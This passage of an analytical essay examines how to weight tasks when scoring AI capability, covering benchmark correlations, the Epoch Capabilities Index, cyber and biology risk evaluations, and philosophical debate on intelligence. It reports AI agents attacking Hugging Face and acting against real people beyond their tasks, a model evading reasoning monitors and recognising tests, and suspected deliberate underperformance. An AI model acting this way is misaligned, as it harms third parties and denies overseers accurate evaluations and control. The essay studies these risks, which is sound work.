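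Model size explains part of the correlation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied models' results on 19 kinds of reasoning task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. If tasks correlated at 0.48, the two evaluators' totals would still correlate at about 0.82.

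Kearns also found a main factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and argues that it is mostly a proxy for size. In a model that adjusts for size, no factor dominates, and the two largest explain 41% and 36%. But this model also rescales the scores, and rescaling them without using size gives almost the same split (41% and 37%). So the rescaling, not the adjustment for size, seems to have removed the dominant factor.

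Mixing old models with new ones has a similar effect. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main factor's share fell only from 90% to 77%, so the passage of time cannot explain most of that share. After removing the main factor, he found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. He interprets this as models gaining one skill partly at the expense of another, but the method produces negative correlations by itself. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero, with positive values offset by negative ones. This alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found.

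Shared training data could also produce a common factor. Most developers train on much the same internet text, and they know which benchmarks their customers look at. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that the benchmarks may also contribute, because many of them test nearly the same thing.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, but they pay to develop them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second factor, on which models score highly if they are good at using computers and completing long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced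 mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on programming. Epoch AI says this evidence is weak, because the factor was only borderline significant.

The two worlds differ most on tasks that no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a strong model should do well on those too, and its benchmark average is a good guide whatever the weights. In the contingent world, it might fail them completely. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, so no analysis of them could have shown that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage. High correlations make the weights less important for the tasks that the benchmarks cover, but they help little in deciding which other tasks to count.

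### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to measure the common factor. Its statistical model uses one set of scores to estimate a capability for each AI system and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A system's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. Suppose systems with an ECI of 150 score 50% on a benchmark, and every ten points of ECI triples the odds of a correct answer. A system at 160 should score 75%, and one at 140 should score 25%. With a steeper slope, the same ten points would change the score more.

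This allows comparisons between systems tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough other systems have been tested on both sets. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each system. The model sets the weights, giving more to the benchmarks that carry the most information about capability. Epoch AI still chooses which benchmarks to include, and it looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. A system that excels in one specialised field may get a low ECI.

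Separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity show how much the selection of benchmarks matters. A system with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a system with a general ECI of 160.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and says that in theory a ten-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, the size of the intervals comes from the model's assumptions. Stretching the top half of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would leave the ranking and every prediction unchanged, but would make recent progress look faster. The objection therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but it weakens claims about the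 speed of progress unless other evidence supports the choice of scale.

### Reporting a profile instead of a total

Evaluators can also leave the weights to the people who will use the results. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose describing tasks and systems on the same scales. They rate each question by how much it demands of abilities such as reasoning or knowledge of a field. A system's results on many rated questions show what level of demand it can handle on each scale. Unlike IQ scores, these levels do not depend on any population.

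The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with ratings on 18 scales.

A user can combine a system's profile with the mix of tasks in their own work to predict how often the system will succeed. Suppose the profile shows strong knowledge but weak reasoning, which implies a success rate of 90% on questions that mainly need knowledge and 20% on those that mainly need reasoning. If 80% of a firm's questions are of the first kind, the system should get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of them right. A firm with the opposite mix should expect 34%. Both firms can use the same profile with their own weights. Goertzel's definition also left the weights open, but it could not predict how a system would do on tasks the system had not yet tried.

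Whether this works depends on how good the predictions are. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a system would answer a question correctly. They report that it predicted well on new questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks left out of its training. They also found that average benchmark scores are a poor guide to success on individual questions. If their result holds for real work, it would answer much of the objection about inference, at least for work that people can rate on the 18 scales. But the questions all come from existing benchmarks, and the gap described earlier between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index shows how much results can change with the type of work.

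Even with a profile, someone has to decide which abilities get a scale, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose ones that are meaningful to people. An ability without a scale is missing from every prediction, whatever weights the user supplies. Some users also have to choose the weights themselves. A firm can count the questions its staff handled last year, but someone who wants to know how capable AI systems are in general has no such record.

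## Which weighting answers a safety question

Whether an AI model is safe to release is a narrower question than how capable it is in general, because the answer usually depends on a few dangers. The main ones include that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack, help a novice make a biological weapon, or automate AI research, which could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models.

### Carrying out a cyberattack

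In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had passed its hardest hacking test so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network (or *cyber range*) that a model tries to take over. The network has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

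The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a much smaller difference. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for Sol. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so four points is about three and a half months of progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the same two models on separate hacking skills.

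| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 162 | 166 |
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

When a task has many steps, a small rise in general ability can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as one of AISI's earlier ranges does, and failure at any step ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it about 72% of the time. A benchmark score that averaged success across the steps would rise by only nine points. Real models can often retry a failed step, so this arithmetic exaggerates the effect. Even so, the ECI could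 be accurate and still give little warning of the result on Zero Energy.

AISI's cyber results in the first half of 2026 also exceeded the trend in its earlier results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability (here 80%). In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. A year of growth from there would give about 45 minutes at the November rate and 94 minutes at the February rate. Well within that year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, in every attempt.

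The ECI's growth had also sped up, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but Epoch AI dates that change to April 2024, two years before the jump in hacking. The comparison is rough because the ECI's scale is arbitrary. The table avoids this problem by comparing the same two models on each test.

Legg and Hutter's formula includes Zero Energy but gives it almost no weight. Even if the shortest program for the range had only 10,000 bits, which is surely far too few, a model that always succeeded and one that always failed could have Υ values that agreed to 3,000 decimal places. Practical tests based on program length might still detect a general improvement. But on SuperARC newer models often did worse than older ones, while AISI found hacking ability rising fast.

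Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score has no component for programming or security, and they saw the lack of long-term memory as a major obstacle to AGI. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its memory score is unknown, but if it is still zero, the model was able to work on a single attack for nearly two days despite that score.

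The change would barely affect a wage-weighted score either. If professional security testers earned 0.2% of all wages, going from complete failure to complete success at their work would add 0.2 points to a system's score. Economic data are more useful for estimating how many attacks people could afford. A successful run cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a criminal with $10,000 could pay for about 23 runs with the first model or 59 with the second. In a risk model, the lower cost would raise the expected number of attempts.

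A risk weighting would give Zero Energy a lot of weight, but the range covers only part of a real attack. It ran automated protection software without any human defenders, and Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a model would get into a network from outside or avoid a security team. On Irregular's tests, Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection. Evasion may deserve the most weight when a company watches its network closely, and Astra may then be only slightly more dangerous than Sol, but it is much more dangerous when nobody is watching the network.

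Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), drew a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He advised organisations to fix known flaws within hours rather than days, which is more specific advice than an ECI of 166 could have supported.

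Evaluators who weight tasks by risk can still disagree about the target. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at that level, while Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack *fully* hardened targets. Both can be right, because "hardened" can describe anything from a well-run office network to a system with almost no known weaknesses.

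### Helping a novice make a biological weapon

Whether AI helps a novice depends on the novice as well as the AI, so testing the model alone cannot show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed a core sequence meant to resemble making a virus from its genetic code.

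Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. People with AI were also more likely to reach almost every intermediate step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

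The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models are also more than a year old. The newest model that participants used for a substantial part of the trial was GPT-5, whose ECI of 150 is 16 points below GPT-6 Astra's. The trial therefore cannot show how much a current model would help.

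The study by Hong and colleagues is still useful for comparison with benchmarks. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, and the best models had reached expert level on some of them. Yet participants struggled to get accurate, specific answers from the models, especially for the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text for showing someone how to handle cells. A benchmark of expert questions doesn't test whether a beginner knows what to ask or can recognise a wrong answer.

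AISI found a larger effect on a different outcome. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also describes novices succeeding at difficult laboratory tasks. This doesn't contradict the trial, because people can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. But an evaluator who measured only plans would see a much larger benefit from AI than an evaluator who measured only finished work.

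The other weightings are of little use here. The KoLMogorov Test includes sequences of human DNA, but finding a short program for a sequence has little to do with growing cells. The AGI score tests biology only at secondary-school exam level, so it cannot distinguish a model that knows school biology from one that knows advanced virology. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out physical work.

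A risk weighting needs an estimate of how much AI raises the chance of success, and a trial like this comes closest to providing one. But the estimate is very imprecise. Applied to the 6.6% success rate without AI, the trial's margin of error allows anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 11. With the other numbers from the earlier pathogen example, expected harm could be anywhere from $50 million a year lower to $110 million a year higher. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials and tested the steps as separate tasks, so a real attacker would have to do much more than the trial's participants did.

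### Automating AI research

A simplicity-weighted test is more plausibly relevant to AI research, because finding a short program that explains some data resembles part of what a scientist does. But SeqCoder-8B's failure on real data showed that success at this kind of test is weak evidence of research ability. The AGI score covers reasoning and mathematics but not designing or running experiments.

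Economic benchmarks test long, practical tasks, but mostly in fields other than AI development. OpenAI has an internal successor to GDPval that covers areas such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain is relevant to an employer, but better slides and spreadsheets are weak evidence of whether the model could train its own successor.

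Even general indices can rank models differently depending on which skills they weight most heavily. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the overall ECI by 166 to 164, as Lee reports, and set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics version. Fable 5.1 led on the software version by 167 to 164. Someone worried about automated AI research should probably give more weight to the software score, since much of that research consists of writing and running code.

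Tests on real research work are more direct. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two had the highest ECI scores of any model. Yet in the same month OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. These findings are compatible, because a model can greatly speed up researchers without being able to replace one. In addition, Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks are only a partial substitute for a developer's.

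METR (2026), a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, notes that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it harder to use time per task to measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a programmer can do a task alone in 30 minutes, while an agent takes 60. A programmer who runs four agents at once finishes four tasks in an hour instead of two, even though time per task would show their speed had halved.

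METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* avoids this by testing the agents alone, on more than a hundred software tasks. It reports time horizons for 50% and 80% reliability. The 80% horizon is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. Which one matters depends on the danger. An attacker who succeeds in only 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, so even the 50% horizon can understate the threat (unless the early failures alert the victim). A laboratory that wants to leave an agent unsupervised with an expensive experiment needs much higher reliability, and even the 80% horizon may overstate what the agent can be trusted to do.

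METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It warns that its current tasks give unreliable estimates above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached by May 2026. A time horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail often, so estimating it requires tasks that the model fails. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours. If a model always succeeds at that length, the results can't show whether its reliability would drop at 20 hours or at 200.

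To continue its comparison, AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what those models can do.

Adding longer tasks would help, but measuring how long they take humans requires experts who will spend days on each one. Adding them also makes comparisons with earlier models harder. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

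Risk-weighted tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and preparing Zero Energy, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still report that these models succeed, but the success rate on this range cannot measure how much better later models are.

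### Whether general scores predict danger

Specialised tests are slow to build, so evaluators have good reason to watch general scores too. A rise in a general index could prompt them to look again at what models can do, including things for which nobody has written a threat model. If dangerous skills tend to rise with general ability, anyone can also get a rough idea of them from public benchmarks, without a secure laboratory.

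Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found strong support for general capability and hazardous knowledge rising together. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score, which captures the main factor behind the differences between models. They then compared this score with results on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.86 means that the more capable of two randomly chosen models will also have the higher cybersecurity score about 84% of the time.

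These models ranged from very small to fairly large, which makes high correlations easier to get. Training compute predicted the hazardous-knowledge scores about equally well. The test also measured knowledge, which Hong and colleagues later showed can be far from practical help for a novice. So the study is good evidence that larger models contain more dangerous knowledge, but much weaker evidence about which of two leading models could do more harm.

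Evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra, which led the ECI, also scored 100% on a benchmark of software exploits, according to OpenAI. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but did not improve on every test of dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, notes that its results fell slightly on one set of biological tests and rose slightly on a more demanding set. Mowshowitz worries, but does not conclude, that the model was deliberately underperforming.

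One weak skill can also determine whether an attack succeeds. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on 70 short hacking tasks. On the 32-step range, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, while Opus 4.5 did about as well as another open model, GLM-5.2. AISI could not tell whether the models that failed lacked hacking skills or the ability to keep to a plan through a long attack. If DeepSeek's problem is planning, a user might fix much of it with better software around the model, and its short-task score would then be a better measure of the danger than its score on the range.

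The opposite case is a program with one exceptional skill. Suppose it scores 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws and 5% on each of 19 other tasks. Its average is below 10%, which would look harmless on any general index. Ren and colleagues tested general-purpose chat models, so their results don't rule out such a program, which a developer could train deliberately.

A general score is therefore more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe. An ECI well above that of every model tested so far is enough reason to run cyber and biology tests before release. A low score is a poor reason to skip those tests, particularly if the developer trained the model for a dangerous field.

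### What a system can do and what it tends to do

In most of these tests, someone told the model to attempt the task. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, though OpenAI had not intended them to. Knowing beforehand that the agents were capable of the attack would not have shown whether they would try it.

OpenAI says that Astra, which later became its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, was not involved. Ranking models by hacking ability would therefore not have identified the ones responsible. Astra's absence doesn't show that it is better behaved, since it may never have been in the same situation.

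*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took "sustained action against real people" beyond their task, and describes this as one of several such incidents across the field. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access controls and started monitoring the tests as they ran.

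Researchers use *propensity* to mean what a system tends to do. Suppose two models have the same score on every test of hacking ability, and each can break into a certain kind of network in 90% of attempts. One makes an unrequested attempt in one run out of 100,000, and the other in one run out of 100. Over a million runs, the first breaks into about 9 networks and the second into about 9,000, yet both get the same overall score however those tests are weighted.

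The risk formula accounts for propensity through the number of attempts. In a threat model about criminals, that number depends on people, but when the AI system itself might start the attack, it depends on how often the system tries. Evaluators have to measure this propensity separately, by giving the system ordinary work and recording how often it does something harmful that nobody requested.

General ability is not a good substitute for that measurement. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting three kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training (correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43). Resisting a malicious user is different from behaving well without one, but both depend on how a model uses its abilities.

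Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A successful attack in a test proves that a model can carry out that attack under those conditions, whether or not it recognises the test. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of the model's propensity to behave well elsewhere.

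## Whether intelligence is a natural quantity or a value-laden concept

An evaluator who asks whether a system is safe has some guidance on how to weight tasks, because they know which harms to look for. Someone who asks how intelligent a system is, with no particular use in mind, lacks that guidance. *Realists* about intelligence think the question still has a right answer. They hold that intelligence is a real property, like temperature, and that a weighting is right to the extent that it tracks this property. Their opponents think "intelligent" is partly a term of praise, so any weighting reflects what matters to someone.

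### The realist view

An agent would have Legg and Hutter's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" even if nobody tested it. *Optimisation power*, a similar concept from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an agent's ability to steer events towards outcomes that rank high in its own preferences. In 2008 he proposed measuring it, without reference to human abilities, by counting the possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. If about a thousand (2¹⁰) of about a million (2²⁰) possible outcomes rank at least as high, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation.

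The measure depends on how we count outcomes. If a chess game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss, a win is one outcome in three, or about 1.6 bits. If every final position counts separately and one in a thousand is a win, the same win is about 10 bits. The measure also applies to one task at a time, so a total over many tasks still needs weights.

Realists can reply that early thermometers had similar problems. Suppose mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all marked 0 degrees at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. Physicists did not conclude that temperature was subjective. In the mid-nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the way an ideal engine exchanges heat, which does not depend on any particular fluid. Physicists could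 then calculate each thermometer's error. If rival intelligence tests are like thermometers with different fluids, their disagreements are a reason to look for a better theory of intelligence.

Realists can hold that intelligence is a *natural kind* without claiming that it is as simple as temperature. A natural kind is a category that exists in nature and not just by convention, such as gold. The philosopher Richard Boyd extended the idea to less tidy categories such as biological species. On his account, a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism, and no member needs to have them all. Intelligence could be such a cluster, with shared mechanisms linking learning, reasoning and planning. An octopus or a computer could then be intelligent without having every ability that people have.

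Three kinds of evidence would support realism: independent measures that converge, a mechanism that explains why they converge, and successful predictions in settings the measures were not designed for. Thermometry eventually had all three. An early instrument, the thermoscope, responded to air pressure as well as temperature, but better instruments led to better theories of heat, which in turn led to better instruments. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that IQ testing did not develop this way. IQ testers had no benchmark independent of the tests, and they relied too heavily on correlations between test scores. Akbay points out that the content and format of the most popular tests have hardly changed in a century.

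Akbay admits that IQ scores have some predictive success, which is evidence that the tests measure something. But a prediction can succeed without anyone knowing why. Akbay thinks a theory linking intelligence to particular brain regions could still avoid the circularity, to the extent that it draws on more than test scores.

For AI systems, the evidence for convergence is fairly strong on text benchmarks, although differences in developers' budgets could explain much of it. The evidence about mechanisms could improve faster than it has for people, because researchers can run experiments on models that they cannot run on humans. They could train each of many copies of one model on a different skill and check whether its other skills improve. If training in chess and training in translation both improved tax advice, shared machinery would be a good explanation. If each copy improved only at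 the skill it was trained on, the correlations between benchmarks would look more like a result of how developers spend their money.

Even a successful experiment might not determine the weights. Temperature puts all bodies in a single order, because heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one whatever the two are made of. Agents have no such order, because one can be better at chess and another at translation. Realists could treat each task as an imperfect measure of intelligence and give more weight to the tasks that depend most on the shared machinery. This approach is coherent, but it requires a theory of the machinery that nobody has yet. The cluster account offers even less help, because it could show that memory and planning both belong to intelligence without showing how much each should count.

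### Intelligence as a thick concept

Alexandrova notes in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that the philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term *thick concept*. Thick concepts, such as courage and cruelty, both describe and evaluate. To call someone cruel is to condemn them and to say roughly how they behave. *Thin* concepts, such as good and right, evaluate but describe very little.

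*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that intelligence is a thick concept when we say that one person or machine has more of it than another. "Intelligent" describes what someone can do and also praises them for it. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence, and how much each counts, is then partly a decision about which abilities deserve praise.

One objection to treating intelligence as value-laden is that a word can praise something and still refer to a physical property. We praise a knife by calling it sharp, but an engineer can measure sharpness without caring whether the knife cuts anything. The philosopher Ernest Nagel drew a similar distinction in defending value-free social science. In his example, a doctor can *estimate* how far a patient's blood shows the features of anaemia without *appraising* the condition as bad. Similarly, someone who accepts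 Legg and Hutter's formula could estimate an agent's score without approving of anything the agent does.

Nagel's distinction works when people already have a standard. Doctors broadly agree on which features of blood to examine, but people disagree about what the standard for machine intelligence should be. So values need not affect the calculation of a score, but they may affect the choice of weights. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li similarly think that once researchers have chosen the tasks and the standards of evidence, only considerations of truth should determine the results.

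"Intelligent" is a term of praise, and this has had serious consequences. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces how people have used claims about mental ability to justify ruling over others, from Aristotle's defence of slavery to European colonialism. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education, not to rank everyone else. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a general ranking, and during the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to argue that some races were more intelligent than others. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws, although he later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

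Cave says that this history does not discredit all of psychometrics, and he takes no position on the science of general intelligence. He is right, since people can misuse an accurate measurement as easily as a bad one. But the history does show that people tend to read a ranking by intelligence as a ranking by worth. It also shows that the high status of intelligence is fairly recent, as Cave notes that people in the eighteenth century considered industriousness and frugality the most important qualities. An evaluator who ranks machines by intelligence rather than, say, reliability has made a choice before assigning any weights.

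### Where values enter the tests

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li look for values at three points in the design of a test. The first is the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark, averaged scores on eight tasks and presented the result as a measure of progress towards general language understanding. HELM, a later benchmark, also tests whether models can detect toxic text. Its designers say they chose tasks for their importance to society, and they list what is missing. Both benchmarks involve value judgements, but HELM's are easier to dispute because they are stated openly.

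Values also affect how researchers check a test. Supporters of IQ tests point out that scores predict education, health and success at work. Those outcomes matter because people care about them, and somebody has to decide which ones a test should predict. Realists can partly avoid this problem by also checking predictions about things that nobody values, such as how quickly someone presses a button. It remains a problem for anyone who chooses task weights by their predictive power, because different outcomes favour different weights.

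Finally, a test can change what it measures. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children may do worse later, which makes the test look accurate. AI benchmarks may have a similar effect. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involved matching sequences, which may have favoured transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Success on benchmarks attracts money and researchers, which leads to more success. Realists who point to converging test results therefore have to show that the tests did not cause the convergence.

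Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, extend the argument to definitions of AGI. They find value judgements even in Legg and Hutter's definition, which treats intelligence as a means to any goal. By that definition, a machine that turned the world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent, however worthless its goal. If intelligence also included judging which goals are worth pursuing, a system might deserve credit for refusing a pointless task. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it none, because the environment alone determines the rewards.

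Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that definitions of AGI always depend on assumptions about what is valuable. This combines two claims that Alexandrova separates, that values can determine which subjects researchers study and that values can be part of how researchers define those subjects. A physicist may study superconductors because they could save energy, but that motive is not part of the definition of a superconductor. When Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that a definition of AGI affects which projects attract investment, they are describing the first role. Their case is stronger for the weights in a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, chose equal weights because they wanted to favour breadth, and that preference is therefore part of how their score is defined.

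### Whether every single scale is arbitrary

The case against a single scale does not have to rely on praise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, start from almost the same definition as Legg and Hutter. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Their argument then has three main steps:

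1. There is an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and an agent can be good at some and bad at others.
2. There is no definitive way to divide them into types or to decide how much each type counts.
3. Any single scale is therefore arbitrary, and if the different abilities are only weakly correlated, it also throws away a great deal of information.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They write that however carefully someone built it, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They also point out that human abilities are narrow. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and their plans would fail almost immediately in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Choosing tasks that suit humans therefore seems to them no more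 principled than choosing tasks that suit dolphins.

The second step does not establish the third, because "arbitrary" can mean either that several weightings are reasonable and we have no basis for choosing one of them, or that any weighting is as good as any other. The argument supports the first meaning. If only the first is true, some comparisons can still be secure, because all the reasonable weightings may agree on them.

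For example, suppose that reasonable people give chess between 30% and 70% of the weight and translation the rest. They disagree about how to rank agents A and B from the first section, because A leads only if chess gets more than 4/9 (about 44%) of the weight. Compare A, which scored 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at translation, with an agent F that scores 0.2 and 0.4. A does not dominate F, because F is better at translation. But A leads whenever chess gets more than 12.5% of the weight, so all of these people rank A above F.

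Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one comparison of this kind, writing that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If that is true, almost all plausible metrics agree on this comparison. Their argument still counts against the precise figure of 3.56 and against a strict ranking of systems with very different strengths, but it doesn't rule out ranking some pairs of systems.

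Those who consider intelligence value-laden could reply that rankings agree only because we exclude some weightings as unreasonable. Leike and Hutter's results suggest that when the tasks include every computable environment, some choice of reference machine can reverse almost any ranking. The reply is correct, and we need a reason for each exclusion. Often the reason comes from a purpose. A translation agency has a good reason to reject a weighting that puts 90% on chess, and so do its customers. Without any purpose, it is much less clear what would make such a weighting unreasonable.

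The claim about weak correlations also needs evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several separate kinds of intelligence. But people's scores on different mental tests usually correlate, and so do models' scores on many text benchmarks. The loss of information is therefore modest when we compare similar models on familiar tests, but far greater when we compare a model with a person, since the model may read much faster than the person yet miscount the letters in a word.

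Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such mixtures of strengths and weaknesses *strange intelligence*. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has made an error that hardly any person would, but they sensibly conclude that the error alone does not show that it lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it.

### Defending a weighting that contains values

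Alexandrova argues that science can study well-being even though defining it requires value judgements. A similar argument may apply to total intelligence scores if values enter the choice of weights. Alexandrova defines a *mixed claim* as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers have to decide what counts as doing well in life. "Models trained on more data are more intelligent" is also one if the measure of intelligence uses weights that express what someone values.

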